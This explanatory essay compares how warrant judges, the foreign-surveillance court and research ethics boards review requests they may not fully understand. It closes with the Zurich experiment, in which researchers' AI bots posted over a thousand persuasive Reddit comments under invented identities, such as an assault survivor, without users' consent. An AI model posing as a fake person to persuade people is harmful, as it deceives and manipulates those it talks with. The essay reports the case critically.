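Judges were already this fast before electronic applications. In 1985, Richard Van Duizend and colleagues published a study of 84 warrant proceedings they had observed. The median length was two minutes and twelve seconds, and judges decided 65% of the applications in about two and a half minutes or less. The two medians measure slightly different things, since the earlier study timed hearings with the officer present and the Utah system timed a judge alone with a document. Still, it is hard to blame the speed on software. The software may have increased the number of requests by making them easier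 to submit. Applications in Utah rose from about 27 a day in 2017 to 37 a day in 2019.

Two smaller studies raised similar doubts. One examined nearly 250 drug warrants from San Diego in 1998 and found that officers often relied on stock wording and that a few judges approved most of the warrants. In 2018 the *Salt Lake Tribune* looked at 844 Utah warrants from one month and accused the judges of being too hasty. Its report inspired the larger study.

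### Whether the judges read what they signed

A judge who reads everything should take longer over a long application than a short one. De Figueiredo and colleagues therefore compared the time each approval took with the number of words in the affidavit. The correlation was 0.069, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The median affidavit had 979 words, which would take an average adult just over four minutes to read at 238 words a minute, the usual speed for non-fiction. The median approval took less time than that from start to finish. The researchers conclude that judges skimmed or did not finish reading at least half of the applications they approved.

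The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the clock kept running if a judge opened an application and then answered the phone or went to dinner. Some recorded reviews lasted many hours, and a few such cases can hide a real link between an application's length and its review time. When the researchers controlled for the type of warrant, the judge, the district and the time of day, they found that every 600 extra words added about a minute. Even this does not suggest close reading, because people scan a text for particular words at roughly 600 words a minute.

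Judges who saw the early results objected that some warrants need very little reading. The researchers tested the objection in several ways:

- **Drink-driving cases.** Applications for a blood test are short and nearly identical, and judges typically approved them in just under two minutes. Without them, the median for approvals rose by only 21 seconds.
- **Resubmissions.** A judge who has already refused an application may need to check only the part that was wrong. Counting first submissions alone raised the median by three seconds.
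- **Near-duplicates.** Officers often submit almost the same affidavit for several suspects. Leaving out affidavits that closely resembled others slightly lowered the median.
- **Standard wording.** Much of an affidavit consists of stock phrases and the officer's qualifications. When the researchers used software to count only the words that stated facts, the correlation with time was still close to zero.

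The last test also supports a partial defence of the judges. The median affidavit contained 465 words of facts, which an average reader could read in about two minutes. A judge who went straight to the facts could therefore read them properly and still have most of a minute of the median review time left to decide. The software tended to undercount the facts, so the real margin is smaller, but a three-minute review of an ordinary affidavit does not prove neglect.

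Reviews of a minute or less are much harder to defend. Excluding drink-driving cases and resubmissions, judges approved 1,863 warrants this quickly, about 6% of the total. These affidavits were about as long as the rest, with a median of 438 words of facts, and the median review took 43 seconds. At that pace, a judge would have had to read about 600 words a minute to cover the facts alone, with no time left to decide. One judge took 46 seconds to approve a night-time search that let officers enter without knocking. The affidavit was nearly 2,700 words long, so the judge would have had to read about 3,500 words a minute to finish it.

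The researchers read forty of these fast approvals and found problems in some that a slower reading should have caught. In one case, an officer who wanted to search a phone for evidence of drug offences filled in the form wrongly, and the judge approved it in 39 seconds. The warrant named no owner or address and authorised the police to seize "a rose gold iPhone with a clear case and broken screen protector". Taken literally, it covered any phone of that description. Other warrants gave broad access to people's devices without enough facts to justify it.

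The researchers also read 231 approved warrants drawn at random from the whole set. Most seemed justified, but several had little or no basis. One authorised officers to take DNA from two people because there was a stolen gun under a car seat, with no explanation of how the DNA would help.

### How much the Utah figures prove

De Figueiredo and colleagues concede that they have no independent measure of how many applications deserved approval. Probable cause is a fairly low standard, and officers have good reason to submit applications that will pass, so an approval rate of 98% could be about right. The researchers could not compare refused applications with approved ones, because the state's agencies do not keep the refused ones for long. The data come from one state and end before the pandemic. On the other hand, the recorded times are upper limits on how long judges spent reviewing, because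 they include interruptions and the work of issuing the warrant. Some judges remembered their sessions ending halfway through a review, which might have restarted the clock, but the researchers found no signs of this when they looked.

The differences between judges are better evidence that the system isn't simply efficient. Some approved nearly every request, while colleagues in the same district approved less than 80%. In the district that includes Salt Lake City, the slowest judges took nine or ten times as long as the fastest. These gaps should be much smaller if the judges were all applying the same standard to similar requests. The requests may have differed, which would explain part of the gap, because police officers told the researchers that they sometimes held an application until a judge they preferred came on duty.

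In a comparison relevant to Bishop, judges with law degrees were less likely to approve warrants, with odds about 0.4 times those of judges without one, and took over five minutes longer on average. This is too little evidence to conclude that a law degree makes the difference, because the comparison includes only about four judges without one. Of the judges whose education the researchers knew, only eight had no law degree, and about half of those sat in a district that the calculations had to leave out.

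A hasty review is more serious because defendants seldom challenge the evidence later. In a 1983 study of 7,500 criminal cases from nine counties in three states, defendants asked the court to exclude physical evidence in fewer than 5% of cases and succeeded in 0.69%. Judges seldom find out whether a search they approved turned up anything, so they cannot learn from their mistakes. Some may not regard the first review as very important. In a 1970s survey of Virginia's courts, some judges reasoned that the police know the facts best and a trial will test them later, so "the magistrate should generally issue the warrant".

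### Proposed remedies

Several of the study's proposals would give judges the feedback they lack. Courts could have a colleague review a randomly chosen hour of a judge's decisions live, or ask judges to go over past decisions with police, prosecutors and defence lawyers. Judges could also see how long they spend on each review and how often their warrants lead to evidence. Many of the judges the researchers spoke to were shocked that any review took under a minute, and had probably overestimated how long their own took. Defence lawyers could use the same records to find approvals worth challenging.

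The researchers advise against a compulsory timer, which would delay officers without necessarily making judges read the warrants. Bishop's case supports this advice, because he spent five to ten times as long as the median Utah judge and still approved an invalid warrant. Another proposal is to require prosecutors or police chiefs to review some types of warrant, which would add legal knowledge but not independence. Prosecutors had approved Hylton's three earlier geofence warrants.

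More money for the courts would give judges more time, and some of it could pay for magistrates who do little but review warrants. The study suggests that panels of magistrates could handle technically complex requests, including those for digital records held by companies. Such a panel would probably have made the most difference in Chesterfield County. A magistrate who saw geofence applications every week would soon learn that Google's positions were estimates and that the second step had no geographical limit. But the panel would hear repeatedly from the same officers, unopposed, and the study notes that judges may come to trust applicants they know and read their requests less closely.

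## The secret surveillance court and its search for technical advice

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court is a rough precedent for the panels of specialised magistrates that de Figueiredo and colleagues suggest for Utah. It reviews the government's requests for secret surveillance and little else. It hears mostly from the same Justice Department lawyers, and almost never from anyone who opposes them. Congress created the court in 1978. The Chief Justice of the United States picks its eleven judges from the federal trial courts, each for a single seven-year term, and they take turns on duty in Washington for a week at a time.

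At first the court approved surveillance only of particular targets. Patel and Koreh, in *Amici Curiae in the FISA Courts* (2021), describe how it later began to approve whole programmes as well:

| Type of request | What the judge approves | Who decides whether a given person qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| Order for one target | Surveillance of a foreign power, such as a terrorist group, or of its agent | The judge, who must find probable cause |
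| Bulk phone records, 2006 to 2015 | Mass collection of call records, with rules for searching them | The National Security Agency (NSA), under a standard in the court's order |
| Section 702 certification, from 2008 | A year's rules for choosing foreign targets abroad and for handling their communications | The intelligence agencies |

In the last two rows, the judge has to assess rules for running a large computer system and then trust the applicant to follow them.

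### Changes before the formal decision

Judge Reggie Walton, who then presided over the court, described its procedure to the Senate in his *July 29, 2013 letter to Ranking Member Grassley* (Walton, 2013). The government normally submits a draft application at least seven days before it wants a decision. A lawyer on the court's staff checks the draft against the statute, often phones the Justice Department with questions, and writes an analysis of its weaknesses for the judge on duty. The judge may be ready to sign, or may want more facts, a shorter period, regular reports or a hearing. The staff lawyer relays this to the government, which can amend the application, argue for it, submit it unchanged or drop it.

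If a request involves a new technology, the court's staff may call a meeting with the government. A witness from the agency also attends any hearing. In this procedure, the court gets its technical information from the government, which is also the applicant.

These negotiations help to explain the court's approval rate of over 99%, which counted only final applications. Walton's *October 11, 2013 letter to Ranking Member Grassley* gave a more useful figure, reporting that the court's questions or actions led to substantive changes in 24.4% of the matters submitted from July to September 2013. Walton conceded that it could be a judgement call whether a change was substantial and whether the court alone had caused it. The figure also combines changes to the government's information with changes to the powers it received, so it may include cases where a judge made the government add facts but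 approved exactly the surveillance it first wanted.

Walton also noted that judges in ordinary criminal cases approve an even larger share of wiretap requests. From 2008 to 2012 they turned down 5 of 13,593. Statistics on the surveillance court have since become more informative. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts counts draft applications, while the Department of Justice counts final ones, according to a department report for 2025. The office recorded 352 applications in 2024.

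### The phone-records failure of 2009

In one large programme, these checks missed daily violations for more than two years. In May 2006 the court first allowed the NSA to collect call records in bulk from phone companies. The records showed which numbers had called each other, when and for how long, but not what anyone had said. Nearly all the records concerned people the FBI was not investigating, so the court restricted their use. Analysts could search the records for a number only if the NSA had a "reasonable, articulable suspicion", based on specific facts, that the number was linked to a terrorist group.

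A declassified order of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2009) describes how this restriction failed. The NSA kept an "alert list" of phone numbers that interested its counterterrorism analysts. Every day a computer compared the list with the incoming call records and notified the analysts of any match. The agency pursued a match only if the listed number had passed the suspicion test. But the comparison itself used the call records, which the court had forbidden for numbers that had not passed. On 15 January 2009, only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list (about 11%) had passed.

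The NSA had told the court otherwise. In August 2006 it reported that the list held 3,980 numbers and that every foreign number on it had met the standard. Judge Malcolm Howard received the report, about eighteen pages long, the day before a hearing, reviewed it, and asked the agency's witness to affirm that it was true and accurate. The NSA gave much the same description in its later reports, up to December 2008.

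An NSA lawyer had drafted the first report and asked colleagues to check that everything in it was true. Those who knew the system did not correct the mistake. The agency later explained that the people reviewing the draft had never fully understood what the others meant by its terms. Some staff thought the court's restriction covered only "archived" data, meaning records already in certain databases. The NSA admitted that "there was no single person who had a complete technical understanding" of the system.

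Walton, who wrote the 2009 order, said this reading of "archived" "strains credulity". It would have let the NSA choose whether to obey, since the agency decided when to archive a record. He also doubted that a misunderstanding over words was the real cause. The agency had said it was unsurprising that its lawyers approved the alert list, because the procedure resembled those it used for other intelligence. If so, Walton wrote, the cause was the agency's decision to treat these records like any others, despite the court's special rules for them.

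Training and new software did not stop the violations. Thirty-one analysts unknowingly searched the records over five days in April 2008, using 2,373 foreign numbers that nobody had tested. The NSA retrained them and changed its software so that analysts had to switch on access deliberately. One analyst failed to install the new version and searched for five more untested numbers. Two others searched for another 280, apparently with the new version installed. In February 2009, a review of the whole system found a second automated tool that had been making forbidden searches since 2006.

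On 2 March 2009 Walton barred the NSA's analysts from using the records, with narrow exceptions. He let the collection continue because the government had repeatedly described it as vital to national security. The agency could still open the records to maintain the system and test repairs, or ask the court for permission to search for a particular number. If someone's life was in imminent danger, it could search first and notify the court by 5 p.m. on the next business day. To regain regular access, it had to finish its review, report every further violation, and swear that it had tested its technical fixes and shown that they worked.

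The NSA later regained regular access. In 2012 it used 300 numbers as starting points for searches, according to a government privacy board's report that Patel and Koreh cite. The agency, not the court, decided whether a number met the standard.

A more expert judge might not have caught the false description any sooner. Howard asked whether the report was accurate, and the people who should have known had not corrected the error. An expert might have asked for a diagram of the system or a sample of actual searches, and might have learned that nobody at the NSA could explain the whole system. But the court still depended on the agency for answers, and Walton acknowledged that the court had to "rely heavily on the government to monitor this program".

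Walton's response required little technical knowledge. He saw that earlier fixes had failed, refused to assume the latest ones would work, and made the applicant study its own system before using it again. Owsley's task in Texas was easier because his applicants clearly could not answer his questions. The NSA, by contrast, had given the court a clear and detailed account, and the court learned that it was wrong only when the government itself reported a violation in January 2009.

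### Outside advisers

After Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, revealed the phone-records programme in 2013, critics argued that the judges had heard too little about its effect on privacy. Congress responded with the USA Freedom Act of 2015, which allows the court to appoint an amicus curiae, an outside adviser who is not a party to the case. If a request involves a novel or significant interpretation of the law, the judge must either appoint an amicus from an approved pool or find that an appointment is "not appropriate". The judge does not have to explain this finding. In any other case the judge may appoint an amicus, including one with technical expertise.

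In the first published decision under the new law, Judge Dennis Saylor acknowledged that the legal question was novel or significant, but he appointed nobody because he thought it had only one reasonable answer. Commentators including Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center for Justice, which campaigns for limits on surveillance, objected that he had confused "not appropriate" with "unnecessary". Their objection is stronger for technical questions, because a judge who misunderstands a system may not realise that a question about it is difficult.

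The 2017 renewal of Section 702 raised such questions. Under Upstream, a part of that programme, the NSA scanned internet traffic in transit and collected messages to or from its targets, and messages that only mentioned a target's email address or phone number. Some arrived bundled with other people's messages, including those between Americans in the United States, and the agency said it could not separate them. In 2011 Judge John Bates ruled that the safeguards for these bundles were inadequate. He approved revised safeguards under which analysts could not search Upstream data for information about Americans.

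Five years later, the court learned that NSA analysts had been running such searches anyway. Judge Rosemary Collyer accused the government of an institutional "lack of candor" and delayed the renewal for several months, but let the programme continue. In April 2017 she approved a new arrangement in which the NSA would stop collecting messages that only mentioned a target, and in return its analysts could search the remaining Upstream data for Americans. Collyer recognised that some purely domestic messages would remain in that data. She appointed no amicus and, according to Patel and Koreh, did not make the finding that the law requires when a judge decides not to appoint one.

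A group of senators asked the court to appoint a technical amicus. Collyer replied in August 2017 that finding suitable experts "has not proved to be a simple matter". They had to be eligible for security clearances, report their foreign contacts and let the government review their writing before publication, which worried some candidates. *USA Freedom Act Scofflaw Rosemary Collyer* (2017), a post on the surveillance blog emptywheel, quotes her letter and calls this a lame excuse. It names a candidate, Steve Bellovin, who had been chosen as technical adviser to the government's privacy board and had co-written a paper on where the addressing information in internet traffic ends and the content begins. The post considers this precisely the issue Collyer had avoided. Finding one plausible candidate doesn't prove that a whole pool was easy to recruit, but the court needed only one expert for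 the April decision.

The court designated its first technical experts in October 2018. They included Ben Johnson, a former NSA computer scientist, and Robert Lee, a digital-forensics specialist who had been a government witness in a lawsuit over NSA surveillance. Its list of *Individuals Designated as Eligible to Serve as an Amicus Curiae* shows it added two technology executives in 2021. Someone who has worked on the NSA's systems may be better at spotting a misleading description of them, but may also share the agency's assumptions. Johnson served in one case in 2018 and one in 2019. When Patel and Koreh wrote, nothing about either case was public, so they could not tell whether his advice had made a difference.

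Appointments of all kinds became more common after Snowden's disclosures. Patel and Koreh count two in the previous 35 years, six in the next two years, and 17, in 13 cases, during roughly five years under the new law. These figures include the small court that hears appeals. There were none in 2017, and that December the defence lawyer John Cline resigned from the pool because he had not received a case in more than two years.

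Nobody outside the court knows how many cases should have had an amicus. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts publishes the number of appointments each year and the number of times a judge found an appointment inappropriate. But when a judge does neither, as in April 2017, the case is not counted.

When the court does appoint an amicus, the amicus has little time to learn a classified system. A judge reviewing Section 702 used to have thirty days from the government's submission. The statute now allows up to sixty if there is an amicus, as the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2025) noted when it appointed one to help review a submission of 17 January 2025. The court's deadline for that review became 18 March.

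### How closely the court looks

James Boasberg, a former presiding judge, has said that the court is no rubber stamp, according to Law360's *US judge says FISA court not rubber stamp for US intelligence agencies*. The court's record partly supports him. Walton cut off the analysts' access in 2009, Bates rejected the government's safeguards in 2011, and Collyer delayed a renewal for months. Although emptywheel criticizes Collyer, it considers the court better than its reputation. It credits Walton, Bates and others with diligent efforts to make the NSA follow the law, and reports that the court has at times demanded more for location data than criminal courts do.

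Boasberg added that most decisions are simple and concern a single target. If the government shows him why it thinks someone is a spy, he said, "I'm just signing off", and he doesn't write an opinion. The target rarely gets a chance to challenge the order.

In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found major errors and omissions in the FBI's applications to the court to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. The department conceded that at least two of the four orders had lacked probable cause. The inspector general then examined 29 other applications. Four had no file of supporting documents, and the rest had an average of about twenty apparent errors or poorly supported facts each. After searching its other records for support, the FBI counted only 64 errors in the 14 applications it reviewed, and considered one of them material.

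Even by the FBI's more favourable count, the court had approved applications with mistakes it had not found. Its staff can judge whether the facts in an application meet the legal standard, but they cannot easily see what the FBI left out. The court appointed David Kris, a former head of the Justice Department's national security division, to advise on reforms. He recommended more audits of the applications' accuracy. Boasberg made FBI field agents attest that they had disclosed any contrary facts to their superiors, but he did not require the extra audits.

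Patel and Koreh conclude that the reform has mostly disappointed its supporters. The judges rejected most of the amici's legal arguments and forced changes only when there was overwhelming evidence of violations. Three of the five lawyers then in the pool had held senior national-security posts in government. Patel and Koreh measure success partly by whether the court endorses the government's position less often, which is an imperfect test of scrutiny because a judge can consider an argument carefully and still reject it. They do credit the amici with making judges answer arguments about civil liberties, sometimes in opinions that the public can read.

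Their more serious criticism is that the court gives little weight to risks until it has evidence of abuse, which the government usually holds. The Page and phone-records cases both fit this description. The court responded firmly once it learned of the violations, but it did not discover them itself.

### Section 702 in 2026

Section 702 allows the agencies to obtain foreigners' emails, calls and messages from American companies without a separate order for each target. On 17 March 2026 the court approved another year of collection but objected to the software the agencies use to filter the data. Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026) reports that the government had until 16 April to appeal or fix the problem.

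The objection concerned searches for Americans' communications, which the agencies collect when an American is in touch with a foreign target. In 2024 Congress wrote the FBI's internal approval procedures for such searches into law. But FBI staff could also use an "Advanced Filter Function" with a drop-down menu to review the communications of people in contact with a target. The Justice Department concluded that selecting a person from the menu was a new search of the raw data. The FBI switched the tool off, but the government had too few records to tell whether past searches had followed the rules.

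According to the Brennan Center for Justice, which relies on press accounts of the still-secret March opinion, the FBI had been using another such tool, and the NSA and the Central Intelligence Agency had similar ones. Goitein told The American Prospect (2026) that it remained unclear how analysts picked out particular Americans. The problem closely resembles the one with the alert list, because in both cases the rules for searching were strict but the agencies did not treat their software's searches of the data as searches.

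The FBI's published figures may therefore be too low. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) lists them as 119,383 searches for Americans' data in 2022, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. The Brennan Center argues that the FBI's reported improvement in following the rules cannot be relied on, because nobody audited the searches made with the filter.

Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026. Many Democrats had turned against renewal after President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing-finance official and political ally, to lead the office that oversees the intelligence agencies. Collection has continued because existing orders remain valid until they expire. *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains this and adds that the court still supervises those orders. The current approval runs until 17 March 2027. Companies could challenge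 their orders in the meantime, but *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) found that advocates on all sides expected such challenges to fail.

The provisions on amici appear to survive the lapse. The lapse repealed Title VII of the surveillance act, which contains Section 702, but the amicus provisions are in the earlier part that set up the court. The court was still adding people to its list in February 2026. If Congress does not restore Section 702, however, there will be no yearly review of its rules for the amici to advise on. The government would then generally need an individual order for each target, and Patel and Koreh found no public record of an amicus advising on such an order. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, about a thousand times the number of applications the court received in 2024, so they would have to give up most of them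 or find another legal basis.

By early December Congress had not restored the law. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Jim Himes and Mark Warner, the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees, wanted to renew it before the new Congress meets in January. Senator Ron Wyden opposed renewal without major reforms. Some supporters hoped to add it to the annual defence bill (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*), but in mid-November it was still unclear whether the bill would include it.

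The main reform under discussion would require officials to get a warrant or other court order before searching the data for an American's communications. The FBI currently approves its own searches. Under the reform, a judge would decide about one person on stated facts, a more familiar task than assessing the design of a database. At the 2025 rate there would be about twenty requests a day, fewer than Utah's judges handled in 2019. Intelligence officials object that warrants would slow urgent investigations and stop analysts from following hunches. A warrant rule would also depend on the agencies recognising when their software is making a search.

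## Ethics boards that review research outside their members' expertise

Research ethics boards decide as a group, unlike a judge on the surveillance court, who decides alone. In the United States such a board is called an institutional review board (IRB), and researchers covered by the federal rules, known as the Common Rule, need its approval before they study human subjects. The board can approve a study, refuse it or require changes. Under HHS's *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), it can approve a study only after establishing that the researchers have minimised the risks to participants and that the remaining risks are reasonable in relation to the benefits and the importance of the knowledge gained. The researchers must also choose participants fairly, obtain informed consent where the rules require it, and protect privacy.

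*IRB membership* (2020), section 46.107 of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a board to have at least five members with varied backgrounds. At least one must be concerned mainly with science, at least one mainly with something else, and at least one must have no ties to the institution. If a study needs expertise that the members lack, the board may invite specialists, who can advise but cannot vote. A specialist can explain how a gene therapy might go wrong, and the members then decide whether the risk is worth taking. Because the board doesn't have to invite specialists, the arrangement works only if the members realise when they lack the expertise a study needs.

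On a board with several members, one can catch what the others miss. Sara Huston, a geneticist on a Chicago board, told Kusterbeck (2025, *IRBs Inconsistently Assess Scientific Merit*) about a study that was heading for approval until she objected that it looked less like research than a way for the institution to make money. The board voted against it. Thomas Harter, who chairs another board, invites investigators to the meeting, summarises their study to them and asks what the board has got wrong. When one team wanted to test whether a drug given during surgery reduced shoulder pain afterwards, Harter's reviewers pointed out that earlier studies had found little effect. The board postponed its vote so that the team could explain what was new about the trial.

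The procedure makes approval easier than refusal. For some low-risk research, a single member may approve a study, but only the full board can refuse it. The board must give reasons for a refusal and let the investigator respond, but it need not give reasons for an approval. A single reviewer who does not understand a low-risk study therefore cannot block it, but may still be able to approve it even if it is flawed.

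### How prepared the boards are

*Challenges of Conducting Risk-Benefit Analysis of Early Phase Clinical Trials* (Baugh, Bolcic-Jankovic and colleagues, *Ethics & Human Research*, 2025) reports a survey of the people who chair these boards. The survey covered trials of drugs being tested for the first time in patients with a particular condition. Between November 2022 and April 2023, 148 of 259 eligible chairs, co-chairs and vice-chairs at American medical schools and research hospitals responded. Two thirds found these trials harder to assess than later-phase trials. 38% did not call their board "very prepared" to analyse the risks, and 42% did not call it "very prepared" to assess the value of the knowledge a trial might produce. Yet 91% thought their board did a very good or excellent job.

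The survey asked chairs for their opinions of their boards and did not test how well the boards decide. Its questionnaire, the Center for Survey Research's *National Survey of IRB Chairs Regarding the Review of Risks and Benefits* (2022), defined "prepared" as having sufficient expertise and information, so a chair who felt unprepared may have lacked either one. More expertise would not always help, because only half of the chairs thought laboratory and animal studies provided enough information to judge a trial's risks or benefits.

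Boards seem better prepared to review early trials when they have more experience with them. Baugh and colleagues combined five ratings into a preparedness score out of 15. Boards that had reviewed no early trials in the past year averaged 11.4, and those that had reviewed ten or more averaged 13.6. Chairs may feel more confident about work they do often, but the result fits the case for specialised panels.

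The chairs also reported what their boards relied on "to a great extent":

| Source | Share of chairs |
|---|---|
| The sponsor's own brochure about the drug | 72.6% |
| The expertise of board members | 63.4% |
| Further information about laboratory and animal studies | 44.8% |
| Experts from outside the board | 8.2% |

The most widely used source therefore comes from the applicant's side, as it does in the surveillance court. The chairs also relied on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must clear a new drug before companies test it on people. 91% of chairs took that clearance as some assurance that the risks and benefits were well balanced. Baugh and colleagues call this reliance inappropriate, because the FDA assesses the risks but does not weigh them against the benefits. The boards are responsible for that weighing, and it goes undone if a board assumes the FDA has already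 done it.

The low figure for outside experts is less alarming given that 79% of the boards that reviewed trials for neurological diseases already had a member who knew the field. This may explain why 72% of the chairs said they rarely looked for expertise elsewhere. In *Research Ethics Boards/IRBs May Have Gaps in Expertise* (Kusterbeck, 2026), Bruce Gordon, who oversees five boards at the University of Nebraska Medical Center, says that covering every specialty would take a board of "147 members". Members can also read up on a subject before they meet. Gordon worries more about small boards, because one that reviews ten studies a year may not know whom to consult.

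There are few figures on how often boards consult outside experts. At a tropical-medicine faculty in Thailand, the ethics committee sought outside reviewers for about four studies a month, according to *Is Your Ethics Committee Efficient?*. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research on Research Ethics Board Membership* (Tumilty, Young and colleagues, 2025) examined 38 studies from around the world and found that outside experts were helpful when boards used them, but that little was known about how often they did. Most of the relevant studies did not find a general shortage of expertise, but there were gaps in newer or more complex fields, such as data science and neuroscience.

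Huston's account of a study of sudden infant death shows how consultation can work. The researchers wanted to put cameras on cribs. Board members asked whether AI could identify people in the recordings, whether courts could use the footage in child-abuse cases, and whether visitors such as nannies had to consent. They could not answer these questions, so they deferred the study until legal and privacy experts had advised them. Like the magistrate judges who asked how many bystanders a stingray would reach, they knew what to ask before they were able to judge the answers.

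Some members of an ethics board may vote without judging the whole study independently. Tumilty and colleagues found that scientists and doctors often dominate the discussion. Members from outside science tend to concentrate on the consent form and rely on the scientists to assess the rest of the study. They can still tell whether a participant would understand the form, but they are unlikely to catch the mistake if the scientists on the board misread the method.

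### Different boards, different answers

Boards applying the same rules can reach different conclusions. Shah, Whittle and colleagues (2004) asked the chairs of American boards how they applied the federal rules on research with children, which allow more risk if the child stands to benefit directly. Among the chairs, 113 (60%) counted extra psychological counselling as a direct benefit, and 19 (10%) counted payment for taking part. A scientific consultant could not have settled these disagreements, because they are about what a rule means.

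Boards sometimes agree. *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* followed one standard protocol for a study of healthcare improvement at 14 American hospitals. Thirteen had it reviewed independently, and the fourteenth accepted another board's approval. All 14 approved it without changes, but, as with warrants, approval does not show how closely the boards examined it.

Kusterbeck reports that Michael Wilkes and colleagues studied the written procedures and other review materials of 36 boards. Nearly all the boards' materials mentioned basic matters such as the study's design, but only 53% mentioned reducing bias, and 10% mentioned controlling for confounders, other factors that could explain a result. Wilkes concludes that often "no one is examining the science behind a proposed clinical trial". The documents don't fully support this, because a statistician on a board may check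 for confounders without being told to. But they do show that at many boards, such checks depend on who the members are.

Boards disagree less on some questions as they get used to a technology. Huston recalls that in the 2010s boards disagreed about which genetic results researchers should give back to participants and which risks they should explain, and that some boards were too lenient and others too protective. Huston joined a board to help, and says that boards now handle such data fairly consistently. If that is typical, the early participants in a new kind of research get the least reliable review.

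### Reviewing research on AI

Ethics boards now review research that uses AI. According to the review *Big Data, Biomedical Research, and Ethics Review*, their members are often lawyers, doctors, nurses and laypeople who have rarely had formal training in computer or data science. Brian Jackson, a pathologist at the University of Utah, told Relias Media's *IRBs Are Reviewing Artificial Intelligence Research, Outside Expertise Needed* that researchers may not understand the risks either, because they often use tools built by companies that may not disclose those risks. The board and the applicant can then lack the same knowledge, as the judge and the agents did in Texas.

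Some risks fall outside the boards' remit. One widely used algorithm for finding patients with complex health needs underestimated the needs of Black patients. It did not need a board's approval because hospitals used it to manage care, not for research. Under the Common Rule, even boards that do review a project are supposed to disregard the possible long-range effects of applying its findings, such as effects on public policy. Margaret Levi of Stanford University and colleagues have proposed a separate review for harms to society. Investigators would describe what could go wrong and how they would reduce the risk, then discuss both with panellists who know the subject.

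Several organisations have produced aids for the boards themselves. The most detailed is the MRCT Center's *Framework for Review of Clinical Research Involving AI* (2025), which the center, a research-policy group, wrote with WCG, a company that runs ethics boards. It takes reviewers through seven questions:

1. Is the project research under the federal definition?
2. Does it involve human participants?
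3. What will the AI be used for?
4. What is known about the algorithm?
5. Has anyone analysed its risks?
6. Is the study exempt from full review?
7. Does it pose more than minimal risk?

The fourth question is the most useful for a board without technical members. If the application lacks enough detail, reviewers should ask how far the system has been developed, what its makers intend it for and how they have validated it. Further questions depend on whether the AI is at an early stage, in testing or in use. But the board must still be able to recognise a poor validation study. The framework also notes that full information may be unavailable for proprietary systems, and recommends that boards seek advice on complex or unfamiliar issues.

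Harvard Catalyst's *Educational Resources* include a guide to finding an AI specialist to help an ethics board. It covers the qualifications a specialist should have, where to recruit one, what to ask candidates and how to introduce them to the work. A board can make the specialist a member or consult one from outside, but under the Common Rule only members can vote. A companion guide suggests asking the specialist to assess bias in algorithms and whether anyone can interpret a model's output, and to advise on the board's own use of AI.

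Northeastern University puts more of the work on the applicant. Its *New Form* (2025), a pilot, requires researchers who use AI in a study with human subjects to explain risks such as bias and hallucination (a model's invention of false information), and how they will tell participants about the AI. The form covers minor uses, such as automatic transcription of interviews, as well as chatbots that participants talk to. It would reveal when an applicant cannot answer, but not when an applicant confidently gives a wrong answer, as the NSA did about its alert list.

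No one seems to have published a measurement of whether any of these aids changes what boards decide. Researchers could send the same AI studies, some with planted flaws, to boards with and without the aid and count the flaws each group found. In September, the WHO (2026) added another set of recommendations for ethics committees, researchers, regulators and funders.

### AI assistants for the boards

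Boards could also use AI to review research. In the 2025 survey, 77% of chairs said that a program to summarise the published evidence on a drug's benefits and risks would be mostly or very helpful for early neurological trials. The same share wanted a standard process for weighing risks and benefits, and the same share wanted specific federal guidance, while 57% wanted more training for members. Baugh and colleagues caution that scientists have no settled method for combining the results of many studies, so a summary could hide disagreements the board ought to see.

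*Chat-IRB?* (Porsdam Mann, Seah and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an ethics board further train a language model on research ethics literature and the board's own past decisions, and connect it to current rules and local policies. The model would check applications for missing or contradictory information before submission, prepare a first analysis and compare the case with earlier ones. People would still make the difficult judgements and the final decision. In an early test that the proposal cites, four general-purpose models each found several ethical problems in seven case studies but also missed important ones.

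Porsdam Mann and colleagues discuss several objections. Members who think the AI has done the hard part may engage less with the study and, over time, lose the skill to review one without it. Some people regard even partial delegation as giving up a moral responsibility. A general model may not know what a particular community would accept. Better models should miss fewer problems than those in the early test, but this would probably strengthen the first objection, because members would have fewer chances to catch a mistake. The same problem arises whenever people use AI to help them evaluate AI.

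The paper's main answer to the objection about local context is to train the model on local decisions. That would help with routine studies. But the paper also says that boards lack searchable records of past decisions, so the training material may be poor. A board that has seldom reviewed AI research has few useful precedents on it, and a model trained on inconsistent decisions may learn the inconsistency. The paper calls for pilot studies, which could test for these problems.

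### The Zurich experiment

In April 2024, researchers at the University of Zurich asked the ethics committee of the Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences to review a project on whether AI could reduce polarisation in political debate. According to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, the committee learned that the project consisted of four studies, one of which would use conversational AI agents in online forums, including on Reddit. Swissinfo reports that only this study involved AI bots.

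The committee considered the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that a university spokesperson told the press this after the experiment came to light, and added that the committee's assessments were "not legally binding". The spokesperson told *Washington Post* reporter Ho (2025) that the researchers were responsible for carrying out the project and publishing the results.

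The experiment ran from November 2024 to March 2025, according to Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025). The researchers used r/changemyview, a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that the researchers' bots wrote more than a thousand comments under invented identities, including a survivor of sexual assault, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The people who argued with the bots had not consented to an experiment, and the bots broke the platform's rules.

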